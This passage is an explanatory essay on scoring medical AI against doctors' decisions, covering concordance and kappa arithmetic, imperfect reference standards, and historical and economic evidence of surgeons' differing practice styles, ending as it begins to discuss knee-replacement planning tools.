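# Doctors' decisions as the answer key for medical AI: personal practice style and the problem of a reference that may be wrong

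## What it means to score an AI against a doctor's decision

Medical AI systems read scans, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments. Developers often test such a system on cases that doctors have already decided, and count how often its answer matches the doctor's. The doctor's answer serves as the answer key. But doctors disagree with one another and make mistakes, so the key is wrong for some patients. In those cases, a correct answer from the AI is scored as an error, and an answer that repeats the doctor's mistake is scored as correct.

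In gallbladder surgery, for example, the surgeon has to clip and cut the small duct that leads out of the gallbladder, and the greatest danger is injuring the main bile duct. Surgeons therefore clear away tissue until they can identify each structure, a state they call the critical view of safety. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed excerpts from videos of this operation to GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, and had it predict the next action. At one point the model predicted further dissection, but the surgeon in the video placed the clips, so the prediction was an error when scored against the video. Two surgeons who reviewed the video for the study, one from Hong Kong and one from Singapore, would also have dissected further. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the operating surgeon's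 more lenient reading of the critical view.

Across all the gallbladder videos, the model's first choice matched the operating surgeon's next action 34% of the time. On a random subset of 98 moments, it matched the Hong Kong surgeon's first choice 66% of the time and the Singapore surgeon's 60%. Both of these surgeons had read the model's written reasoning before naming their own preference, which may have pulled them towards its answer, and the figures come from different sets of moments. For both reasons, the model may not be as much better than its 34% score as the higher figures suggest.

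A disagreement like the one over the clips has four possible explanations: the AI is wrong, the surgeon is wrong, both actions are acceptable, or either the AI or the surgeon had information the other lacked. The number of matches is the same in all four cases.

It is common in surgery for both answers to be acceptable, because some steps can safely come in either order. In *SAP-Bench*, an earlier study of gallbladder operations, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the action in the video "just one possible valid approach". GPT-4o matched the preference of one outside surgeon in 38.3% of cases, and that of at least one of two surgeons in 58.5%. Some of that rise is automatic, because adding a second surgeon gives the model another chance to match. The effect is larger in *Management of Dupuytren's Disease*, a study of a condition that bends the fingers towards the palm. Google's Gemini scored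 86.4% when any option recommended by at least one of three hand surgeons counted as correct, but its agreement with each surgeon individually averaged 45.5%. Gemini also named about two options per case, which raised its chance of a match.

It is harder to tell from the score when the doctor and the AI had different information. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch and wait. Guidelines allow either choice, and the doctor has heard the patient's worries about these drugs after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues add that the doctor and the AI may both be wrong, or each partly right.

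*Artificial Intelligence Versus Surgeon Decision-Making for Operative Intervention in Small Bowel Obstruction* (Hawes, Finn and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with surgeons at a Michigan hospital, and here too the AI had less information than the doctors. ChatGPT saw only the written conclusions of CT reports on patients with a blocked bowel, while the surgeons had the patients in front of them. ChatGPT chose surgery for 77.8% of the patients and the surgeons for 50.5%. The surgeons' figure follows from the study's design, because the researchers enrolled 50 patients who had had an operation and 50 who had not. They counted care without surgery as correct if the patient did not need an operation later. By that rule, ChatGPT wrongly chose surgery in 23.2% of cases. A reader cannot tell how many of those mistakes came from poor judgement and how many from having only the report's conclusions.

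### Three kinds of reference

The technical name for the answer key is the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition". Machine-learning papers call it "ground truth", though that term suggests more certainty than most reference standards can offer. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021), a comment by Google Health researchers in *The Lancet Digital Health*, treats the two terms as equivalent.

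References for medical AI come in three main kinds: a decision a clinician made during care, a judgement one or more reviewers made for the evaluation, and a later outcome or test.

Hospitals already record doctors' decisions, so collecting them takes little extra work, but each decision reflects everything that influenced the doctor that day. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) imagines an AI system that recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor to three clinicians. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A junior colleague rejects the recommendation because they are unsure how to handle the drug. Another junior, who accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one too. Two of the three clinicians accepted, but only the internist's answer is reliable information about whether the recommendation was good. If 35 of 50 doctors rejected the drug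 because they were unsure how to handle it, a developer who trusted the count would conclude that the recommendation was poor.

Using reviewers' judgements as the reference removes some of these circumstances. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known system for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose developers trained it on 128,175 graded photographs and tested it against the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists. Few evaluations use that many graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging AI and found that 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more; the studies did not specify the number for the remaining third. In most cases the graders looked at the same image as the AI, so both had little information about the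 patient. Where no reference test exists, researchers often convene an expert panel that sees several kinds of patient information. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues) found that the methods of such panels vary considerably between studies.

Outcomes and later tests come closest to what patients care about. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the data of 1,414,006 patients at 393 American hospitals. Whether each patient died or had a complication was a matter of fact, so anyone could check the predictions against what happened. For many decisions, no record of outcomes or later tests exists, or it exists only for the patients a doctor chose to test or treat.

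In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) put unreliable ground truth first in their list of the field's flaws, ahead of bad thresholds, unstable metrics and poor external validation. They argue that diagnostic categories are often fuzzy or provisional, and that specialists disagree at rates that would be unacceptable in other sciences. Labels from a single expert add both noise and systematic bias. They recommend using several annotators per case, post-mortem diagnoses where these exist, and labels that show uncertainty. The article is an editorial with no new measurements. Its title overstates its argument, which shows that the evidence for many models is fragile but not how many of the models are bad.

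### Practice style and noise

Some errors in a reference are slips. Others come from practice style, a clinician's stable tendency to decide one way, which remains when the patients are comparable and which researchers have measured in surgeons. One source of practice style is the decision threshold, which is how likely a condition or a benefit must seem before the clinician acts. Two surgeons may agree that a patient has a 20% chance of eventually needing an operation. If one operates at 15% and the other at 30%, only the first will operate on this patient, even though they agree on the facts. Cabitza and colleagues point out that thresholds reflect values, since each one trades missed cases against unnecessary treatment.

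In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) examine variability between judgements that ought to agree, such as when two doctors in one city give different diagnoses to identical patients. They divide this variability into three parts, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one surgeon operates on half of the patients and a colleague on a third of similar ones. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two surgeons might operate equally often, but one more readily on the young and the other on patients in severe pain. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

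Practice style is stable, so it includes a surgeon's level and pattern but not occasion noise. A model trained on one surgeon's records can learn that level and pattern, and it will then match the surgeon's later decisions well, whether or not those habits are good for patients. Nothing in the patient's data predicts occasion noise, so it limits how well any model can match the surgeon. If the records come from twenty surgeons and do not show who treated whom, the surgeons' differences in style also look like random scatter.

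### How a wrong reference changes the score

For a yes/no decision the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that exactly one answer is right for each patient, which sets aside the cases where both are acceptable. The model gives the right answer with probability *a* and the reference with probability *r*. Suppose also that their errors are independent: knowing that the reference is wrong about a patient says nothing about whether the model is wrong. With only two possible answers, the model and the reference agree if both are right or if both are wrong. Concordance, the share of cases in which they give the same answer, is therefore

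$$ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

Take a model that is right 95% of the time and a reference that is right 85% of the time. Both are right in 80.75% of cases and both are wrong in 0.75%, so concordance is 81.5%. A perfect model would score 85%, because it would disagree with the reference wherever the reference was wrong. (With more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can differ from each other, and an imperfect model's score drops a little further.)

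The 95% model disagrees with the reference in 18.5% of cases. That figure is made up of 14.25 percentage points where the reference is wrong and 4.25 where the model is wrong. Someone who read every disagreement as a model error would be mistaken in about three out of four.

The formula is also symmetric in *a* and *r*. If the two values are swapped, so that the model is right 85% of the time and the doctors 95%, concordance is still 81.5%. Concordance alone therefore doesn't show whether the model or the doctors are right more often. The FDA makes the same point about medical tests, noting that a new test can agree poorly with the old method because it is better or because it is worse, and that there is "no statistical solution" to deciding which.

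Comparisons between models are less affected, as long as the errors stay independent. Each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds 2*r* − 1 points of concordance, which is 0.7 when *r* is 0.85. At that value, models that are right 90% and 95% of the time score 78% and 81.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but the better model still scores higher.

### Shared errors

It is generous to assume that a medical AI's errors are independent of errors in the reference. A model trained on doctors' decisions learns their habits along with their knowledge. If the same doctors, or others with the same training, also provide the reference decisions, the model and the reference will tend to be wrong about the same patients, and these shared errors are scored as correct.

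The formula needs one more term. Let "model right" and "reference right" each count as 1 when true and 0 when false. The covariance of the two measures how far they rise and fall together, and

$$\text{concordance} = ar + (1-a)(1-r) + 2\,\text{cov}$$

The covariance is multiplied by 2 because a positive covariance raises both the chance that the AI and the reference are right together and the chance that they are wrong together. If the reference is right 85% of the time and an imitator copies all its decisions, including the errors, the covariance takes its largest possible value, 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The first two terms give 74.5%, twice the covariance adds 25.5%, and the imitator scores 100%.

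| Model | Right for the patient | Concordance with a reference that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| Strong, independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| Weaker, independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Imitator, copies every reference error | 85% | 100% |

Concordance now also ranks the models in the wrong order. The imitator scores 15 points higher than the perfect model although it is wrong about 15% of the patients, so a developer who picks the version with the highest concordance will pick the imitator. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) makes the general point that a metric that rewards agreement with a set of labels also rewards the conventions and errors in that set.

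Much weaker dependence can still distort a result. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference finds only half of the true cases and has no false positives. A new test that finds 80% of the true cases appears to find 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's. If the two tests instead have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, the new test appears to find 96%. Dependence can also lower a model's score below what it would be with independent errors, if the model tends to be right on just those patients whom the reference gets wrong. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that dependent errors can bias apparent performance in either direction.

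*False Confidence* (2026) measured how the choice of reference affects the score of an AI model that outlines the neck bones in medical images. The researchers scored the model's output on 76 images twice, once against experts' outlines and once against outlines from a second model. Both models had learned in part from the same expert labels. Performance looked better against the second model because the two models' outlines resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. The difference in performance between patient groups was not significant against the experts' outlines (p = 0.27) but was significant against the second model's (p = 0.026), mainly because the scatter within each group was a quarter as large. The same problem could arise when the reference is a doctor, because it requires only a shared source of error, such as the same medical school or hospital protocol.

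### When the condition is rare

So far a single number, *r*, has stood for the quality of the reference. Evaluators of diagnostic AI usually report sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of well patients whom it clears. An imperfect reference can distort one much more than the other, by amounts that depend on how common the condition is.

If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a reference with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly labels 90 of the ill patients as ill and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 well patients as ill. A perfect model flags exactly the 100 who are ill.

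| | Reference: ill | Reference: well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model: well | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model has made no mistakes, but it flagged only 90 of the 135 patients labeled ill in the reference, so its apparent sensitivity is 66.7%. Its apparent specificity is 98.8%, and overall concordance is 94.5%. If half of the patients were ill, a reference with the same error rates would give the model an apparent sensitivity of 94.7%. Apparent sensitivity is low when 10% of patients are ill because the other 900 are well, so even a small error rate among them produces half as many false cases as true ones.

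Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) explored this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* by simulating 10,000 cases with labels like those a language model might extract from radiology reports. At 10% prevalence, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made a perfect model look about 53% sensitive. The abstract mistakenly gives this result for 95% specificity, where the correct figure is 69%, but the results section reports it correctly. At 90% prevalence the pattern reversed, and the model's apparent specificity fell sharply instead.

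Evaluators can correct the distortion if someone has measured the reference's own sensitivity and specificity. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas. In one worked example, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% against a reference with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and the corrected figure is 91%. The correction is hard to apply to doctors' decisions because it requires knowing how often the doctors were right, and evaluators rarely do. Sherwin also assumes that the test and the reference make independent errors, which is reasonable when they work by different mechanisms. This assumption may hold for a scan and a blood test, but it probably fails for a model that learned from doctors and is scored against them.

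### Kappa and percent agreement

Two raters who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if neither looks at the patient. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that the raters' overall rates of "yes" and "no" would produce by chance, and divides by the largest improvement over chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

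Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots with a hospital team on whether to treat bulging brain arteries that had not burst. The chatbots agreed with the team in 71.6% to 80.0% of cases, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.51.

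Abou Mrad and colleagues construct a starker example. An AI grader checks 100 clinical notes for a safety problem and agrees with clinicians on 90 of them. It misses five problems and raises five false alarms. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the grader has caught 90% of the problems and kappa is 0.8. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none and kappa is slightly below zero, although raw agreement is still 90%.

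Kappa cannot distinguish a wrong model from a wrong reference. In the table of 1,000 patients, the perfect model has a kappa of about 0.74, while the model that copies every error in the reference has a kappa of 1. The FDA warns that both kappa and overall percent agreement can mislead, and discourages using either alone. For example, overall percent agreement can be high even when agreement on the positive cases is very low.

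The FDA addresses this problem mainly through terminology, in nonbinding 2007 guidance that it still lists as final. The guidance covers tests with a positive or negative result. Developers may report sensitivity and specificity if they compare a new test with an accepted reference standard. If they compare it with some other method, they should do the same calculations but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. In the table above, 90 out of 135 would then be a positive percent agreement of 66.7%, which does not imply that the model misses a third of the sick.

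Sensitivity describes patients who have the condition, and without a trustworthy reference nobody knows who those patients are. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the new one may be right. The FDA also warns that percent agreement depends on which method goes in the denominator, even though the word "agreement" suggests a symmetric measure. The model flags 66.7% of the patients whom the reference classifies as ill, while the reference classifies as ill 90% of the patients whom the model flags.

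A developer who wants to report sensitivity can have an expert panel set the reference standard, ideally before the study begins and always without using the AI's results. Sending only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree to further reviewers does not meet that condition, because the AI's results then determine which cases are reviewed, and any errors the AI and the doctor share go uncorrected.

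Chen and colleagues applied the rule to medical AI. They write that when the comparator is not a reference standard, developers should report agreement instead of claiming accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The rule is sound but limited, because it depends on what counts as a reference standard, and the FDA leaves that to "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators. A specialty can accept its members' judgement as the reference standard, and developers may then report "sensitivity" even though those judgements are right no more often than before.

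Percent agreement also doesn't help when two answers are both defensible. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide in advance what a disagreement between clinicians would mean for each question. If the question is factual, such as whether a note preserved the instruction to seek emergency care, a disagreement signals an error for further reviewers to resolve. Competent clinicians differ on whether a note is complete enough, so for that question the evaluator should keep the range of their answers and report where the AI falls within it. They cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The three reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the answer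 key.

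## Surgeons who decide differently about the same patient

Practice style matters for scoring an AI only if it lasts and is large enough to change the score. The American Child Health Association's *Physical defects* (1934), a report on the health of New York City schoolchildren, included an early measurement of how much the decision to remove a child's tonsils depends on the doctor. The association worked with the city's health and education departments, and the insurance company Metropolitan Life funded the work.

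Taking out tonsils was then routine, and 611 of 1,000 children aged about 11 had already had it done. School doctors examined the other 389 and recommended surgery for 174. The association then sent the remaining 215 to other doctors, who did not know the earlier results, and did the same again with the children those doctors passed over. Universität Hamburg's teaching page *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen* gives these counts from a 1945 article by the paediatrician Harry Bakwin.

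| Round | Children examined | Recommended for surgery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 174 | 45% |
| 2 | 215 | 99 | 46% |
| 3 | 116 | 51 | 44% |

After three rounds, 65 of the original 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor received a recommendation for it.

If the doctors had been even moderately good at identifying diseased tonsils, the share recommended for surgery should have dropped sharply after the first round. Suppose 40% of the 389 children needed the operation, and each doctor recommended it for 90% of those children and 15% of the others. The doctors would have recommended surgery for 45% in the first round, as they did. But most of the children who needed it would then have left the group, so the share would have fallen to about 20% in the second round and 16% in the third. If the doctors had instead picked 45% of the children at random each time, the three rounds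 would have yielded about 175, 97 and 52 recommendations, almost exactly the actual numbers.

Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, a report on Bakwin's article, says that the association found little logic in the decisions. More charitably, each doctor may have compared the children in the room with one another and picked out the worse half. Such a doctor sees real differences between tonsils but has no fixed standard for when to operate, and so will find a worse half in any group. Either way, a recommendation for surgery is weak evidence that the child needed it.

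However, the counts are grouped by round, not by doctor, so they cannot show whether some doctors consistently recommended more surgery than others. They are evidence of unreliable decisions rather than stable personal styles.

*Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991) describes an attempt to repeat the survey with written cases. Paediatricians read the cases and rated how likely they were to insert ear tubes, order an X-ray or send the child to an emergency room. The researchers then showed other doctors the cases in which the first readers had been least inclined to act. The new readers were more inclined than the first to insert ear tubes (p = 0.004) and, less clearly, to order X-rays (p = 0.076). Noisy ratings alone would produce some increase, because a case picked for its low first score tends to score higher the next time. But noise should also have lowered the scores of the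 cases in which the first readers were most inclined to act, and those scores did not change. A bias towards action is therefore a reasonable explanation, though the effect looks much weaker than in 1934.

### Neighbouring towns with different rates

Officials in London had already suspected that the examining doctor influenced which children were referred for surgery. A 1925 report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, a collection of public health reports, offers an explanation for a rise in tonsil and adenoid cases among the city's schoolchildren. It notes that referral depended on the individual doctor's experience, with "a rather wide margin for individual difference". The school service had recently hired many part-time doctors, who were younger and perhaps keener to intervene.

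James Alison Glover, a government physician, compared school districts across England and Wales in *The Incidence of Tonsillectomy in School Children* (1938). The number of operations in a district was unrelated to the amount of tonsil disease there. Boys had the operation more often than girls, even though girls had tonsillitis more often. Glover could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. In Hornsey, in what is now north London, operations fell to about a tenth of their former number after a new school medical officer took over in 1929, although the children were much the same as the year before.

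In the early 1970s John Wennberg, an American physician and epidemiologist, found the same pattern in Vermont while studying how the state used its hospitals. According to *Braveheart*, Mahar's profile of Wennberg, 70% of children in Stowe had had their tonsils removed by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, ten miles down the road. Wennberg's own children went to school in Waterbury, but would have gone to school in Stowe if the family had lived about 100 yards further north.

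Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn published the Vermont findings in *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973). They counted the care that all residents of each hospital's area received and compared the rates between neighbouring areas, where people could be expected to be about equally ill. Rates varied widely, and areas with more surgeons and more hospital beds had more surgery. They could not say which rate was right. Hysterectomy rates varied widely, as tonsillectomy rates did. The New York Review of Books reports that a woman's chance of having had a hysterectomy by the age of 70 was 20% in one part of Maine and 70% in another.

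These differences also lasted. In the book *Tracking Medicine*, Wennberg describes regional "surgical signatures" and reports that regions with high rates of an operation in the early 1990s still tended to have high rates many years later. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Modus Operandi* (1984) attributes the differences to uncertainty within the profession, as doctors disagreed widely about how best to diagnose and treat common conditions. That same year, Wennberg gave the name "practice style factor" to "subjective factors related to the attitudes of individual physicians", as quoted by Mahar.

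That phrase goes further than the evidence. A town's rate depends on the decisions of several doctors, but also on the number of beds, how doctors are paid and what patients expect. In *'A Wicked Operation'?*, a history of tonsil surgery in Britain, Dwyer-Hemmings (2018) points out that payment per operation was common into the 1940s, and argues that money and the organisation of health care did more to entrench the operation than any medical theory. These influences don't make the Stowe rate a better guide to what the children needed, but they leave open whether the habit belonged to the surgeon or to the place.

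### The same case on paper

Researchers can rule out differences between patients by giving many surgeons the same written case. The surgeons all read the same history and test results, so any disagreement has to come from them.

*Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (Sacks and colleagues, 2016) presented 767 American surgeons with four emergencies in which the best treatment was uncertain, including a blocked bowel and appendicitis. Depending on the case, between 49% and 85% of the surgeons would have operated. The surgeons also estimated the chances of recovery and of serious complications with and without surgery, and even the narrowest range of estimates was 4% to 100%.

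These shares put a ceiling on concordance. If a share *p* of surgeons would operate, two surgeons picked at random disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

If one of these surgeons supplied the answer key and another took the test, the second would on average score 50% on the case that split the surgeons most evenly and about 75% on the case with the most agreement, although both are qualified to make the decision.

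Differences in the surgeons' estimates of risk and benefit explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. Some of the rest presumably comes from different decision thresholds, and some may be occasion noise, which is variation in how the same surgeon would decide the same case at different times. Each surgeon answered each case only once, so we can't tell these two sources apart.

Some of the variation follows lasting traits of the surgeon. Mroz and colleagues (2014) asked 445 American spine surgeons how they would treat a slipped disc that had come back after an operation. Surgeons with more than 15 years in practice more often chose only to remove the disc material again. Less experienced surgeons, and those who operated on more than 200 patients a year, were more inclined to fuse the vertebrae as well, which is a much bigger operation. An answer key taken from senior surgeons would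 therefore be more conservative than one taken from the busiest surgeons.

How much surgeons disagree also depends on the case. *Personalized decision-making for acute cholecystitis* (Filiberto, Efron and colleagues, 2022) reports a small survey at one teaching hospital, in which 50 surgeons and trainees read two cases of an inflamed gallbladder. In the moderate case, 49 of the 50 were likely or very likely to recommend removing the gallbladder. In the severe case, where the patient's organs had begun to fail and guidelines were ambiguous, only 16 were. By the same formula, two of these doctors would disagree about 4% of the time on the moderate patient and 44% of the time on the severe one, if "neutral" counts as not recommending surgery. A test set made up mostly of moderate cases would therefore make surgeons appear to agree much more than they do on severe cases.

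The estimates in that survey also tended to be too high. For the severe case, 23 of the 50 doctors estimated the risk of serious complications after surgery at "more than 20%", the most common answer. The estimate from a widely used American College of Surgeons risk calculator was 9.2%. Doctors who expected a complication rate above 20% were much less likely to recommend the operation (odds ratio 0.26).

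The survey by Filiberto and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that surgeons recommended against an operation they themselves believed was best for the patient, possibly to spare themselves a complication, a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. The researchers asked how likely the doctors were to recommend removing the gallbladder, but did not ask about their motives or whether they would recommend the alternative, a drain through the skin. A surgeon can think that removal offers the better chance of recovery and still hesitate to recommend it for a patient with failing organs.

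### Doctors who move, and doctors who deliver babies

Surgeons may decide differently about a patient described on paper than about one on the ward. Records of actual treatment avoid that problem, but the surgeons in them treated different patients, which may explain some of the differences in their decisions. Economists have looked for situations in which they can separate the doctor's influence from that of the surroundings.

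Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed cardiologists who moved between American regions and measured how often their heart attack patients received a catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to look for blockages. For every percentage point of difference between the two regions' rates, a cardiologist's own rate moved 0.6 to 0.8 points towards the new region's in the first year, then stayed there. A cardiologist who left a region with a rate of 50% for one with 60% would typically go up by 6 to 8 points and remain 2 to 4 points below the new colleagues.

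Molitor estimates that 60% to 80% of the regional gap comes from doctors' surroundings, such as equipment, colleagues and local routine. The rest stays with doctors when they move, and appears to last. This counts against the idea that regions differ mainly because their doctors have different personal convictions.

Doctors within a region also differ from one another, which a comparison of regional averages does not capture. Epstein and Nicholson (2009) measured these differences for caesarean sections in *The Formation and Evolution of Physician Treatment Styles*, using many years of births in Florida. Caesareans suit this kind of study because obstetricians perform many of them and birth records list many of the mother's risk factors, which researchers can adjust for. The variation between obstetricians in the same local market was about twice as large as the variation between markets.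 The hospital where the obstetricians had trained explained no more than 4% of the differences between them. They learned a little from their colleagues, especially early in their careers, but they did not converge on a local standard.

An evaluator therefore has to consider both surgeons' personal habits and their hospital's routine. Sampling more surgeons from one hospital averages out some of the personal differences but not the effect of the shared routine.

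Doctors with the same operation rate can also differ in how well they choose which patients to operate on, which matters more than the rate itself. Currie and MacLeod (2017), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, used New Jersey birth records to estimate how much each mother needed a caesarean, and then measured how closely each doctor's decisions followed that estimate. If two doctors both perform caesareans on 30% of their patients, but one operates mainly on high-risk women and the other chooses almost regardless of risk, their decisions differ greatly in quality, and an evaluator who looked only at their rates would miss this. Currie and MacLeod estimate that better decisions would mean fewer caesareans for low-risk women and more for high-risk women, with better results for mothers and babies.

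### Could the differences be justified?

Doctors have good reasons to treat similar-looking patients differently. If those reasons explained most of the variation, a surgeon's decision would be a better answer key than it appears from the figures so far.

Patients may want different things. Surgeons in interwar Britain often blamed parents for demanding the tonsil operation, according to Dwyer-Hemmings, and by the 1930s some parents did seek it out. In a study of older Americans on Medicare who moved from one region to another, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) attributed 40% to 50% of the regional variation in the use of care to differences between patients, including both their health and their preferences. But these differences cannot explain why surgeons disagree about a written case, because they are all judging the same patient. They also don't explain what happened in Hornsey,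 unless the parents there changed their minds in the same year that the medical officer changed.

Preferences also depend on what people have learned from doctors. Mahar quotes Wennberg's observation that, in a sample of California physicians, paediatricians' children had fewer tonsillectomies than other physicians' children. Paediatricians had been arguing in their journals for fewer of these operations. The difference probably arose because the parents held a different opinion about the surgery, rather than because their children had healthier throats.

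The argument from skill is harder to answer. Suppose that 80% of patients with some condition recover without an operation. In the hands of a very good surgeon, 88% recover after one, and in the hands of a mediocre surgeon 76%. The good surgeon should then operate and the mediocre surgeon should not, on the very same patient. Both decisions are right, and an answer key that records only "operate" or "do not operate" leaves out the fact that makes them right. (If the mediocre surgeon could refer the patient to the good one, that would be better still, and then the decision not to operate is right only as far as it concerns that surgeon's own hands.)

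Differences in skill may justify some of the disagreement even when surgeons judge the same written case, because a surgeon who says "I would operate" presumably has their own results in mind. Filiberto and colleagues asked surgeons to rate their own technical skill against their peers. Of those who placed themselves in the top half, 37% expected a complication rate above 20% in the severe case, compared with 67% of those who placed themselves in the bottom half. This fits the idea that skill justifies some of the disagreement, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07), and self-ratings are weak evidence of actual skill. Currie and MacLeod offer better support. They treat skill in performing a procedure and skill in choosing patients for it as separate traits, and find that doctors who are better at performing the procedure use it more.

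Skill cannot explain the tonsil survey, since the school doctors were judging whether a child needed surgery and were not going to perform it. It also cannot excuse a doctor who chooses the wrong patients. A surgeon with excellent hands has reason to operate on more people, but still ought to start with those who stand to gain most. To find out how much of the variation skill justifies, an evaluator would need each surgeon's results as well as their decisions. (Radiologists raise a similar problem, since one who reports more pneumonia may have a lower threshold or a worse eye.)

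The last possibility is that the doctor knew something the researcher did not. Francis Moore, a professor of surgery at Harvard, attacked Wennberg's studies in 1977 for "glaring deficiencies". Wennberg and a co-author replied that they had made their data as accurate as medical records allowed. But records can leave out the reason for a decision. A birth record, for example, may omit a worrying trace of the baby's heartbeat that made the obstetrician operate.

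Omissions of this kind do less damage if they fall evenly across doctors, because over hundreds of births every obstetrician will have seen some worrying traces. They mislead when certain doctors see harder patients, as specialists do by referral, because a careful specialist then looks eager to operate. Written cases avoid this problem, but surgeons who would normally examine the patient have to fill gaps in the text with their own assumptions, and they may disagree more on paper than they would at the bedside.

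*Variation literature review and discussion May 2014* (Health Quality & Safety Commission, 2014), an official New Zealand review, sensibly attributes any one clinician's behaviour to all of these influences together.

### What a stable style does to a test set

Random errors in a reference matter less as the test set grows, because errors towards surgery and errors away from it tend to cancel. Adding cases does not remove the effect of a surgeon's style, because a surgeon who leans towards operating does so throughout the test set.

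Suppose that surgeons' operation rates for comparable patients have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the average surgeon would operate on half of these patients. The figure of 10 points is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. If *K* surgeons each supply an equal share of *N* cases, the test set's operation rate will typically miss the average for all surgeons by about

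$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{K} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{N}}$$

The term with *K* comes from style and the term with *N* from chance in individual cases.

| Test set | Typical error from style | Typical error from chance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases from 4 surgeons | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 cases from 4 surgeons | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 cases from 100 surgeons | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

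Collecting ten times as many cases from the same four surgeons barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 1,000 cases over 100 surgeons cuts it by nearly two-thirds. The error is larger when surgeons contribute unequal numbers of cases. If one surgeon supplies 60% of the cases and four others supply 10% each, the error from style is 6.3 points, about the same as with 2.5 equal contributors.

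An error of 5 points is enough to decide a comparison between models. Suppose one model recommends surgery for every borderline patient and another for none. With a fair sample of surgeons, who operate on half of these patients, both models score 50%. If the four surgeons in the test set happen to operate on 55%, the first model scores 55% and the second 45%. A buyer would see a 10-point gap that comes entirely from which four surgeons worked at the hospital.

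The effect is stronger when the model was trained on decisions by the same surgeons, as is often the case for AI planning tools built on surgeons' choices, because such a model tends to reproduce their preferences. If the score then drops at another hospital, the model may be failing on unfamiliar patients, or it may be giving the same advice for the same kind of patient while the surgeons there decide differently. Developers can partly distinguish these explanations by testing on surgeons whose cases they kept out of the training data and by reporting the score for each surgeon separately. Both require records of who made each decision.

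Even a panel of a hundred surgeons can produce a wrong reference answer if most of the profession leans the same way. In the severe gallbladder case, 34 of the 50 doctors were not inclined to recommend removal, so a majority vote would have marked removal as wrong. Filiberto and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 high-risk patients with the same disease, in which those who had the gallbladder removed had fewer major complications than those who received a drain.

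## AI that plans operations, scored against surgeons

In a knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits a metal implant on each. Many surgeons plan the cuts beforehand on a 3D model of the patient's knee. The plan sets the size, three angles and three positions of each implant, 14 settings in all. The supplier produces a default plan by fixed rules, and the surgeon corrects it. The corrected plan is one surgeon's decision about one patient, and developers have used such plans to train AI and to score it.

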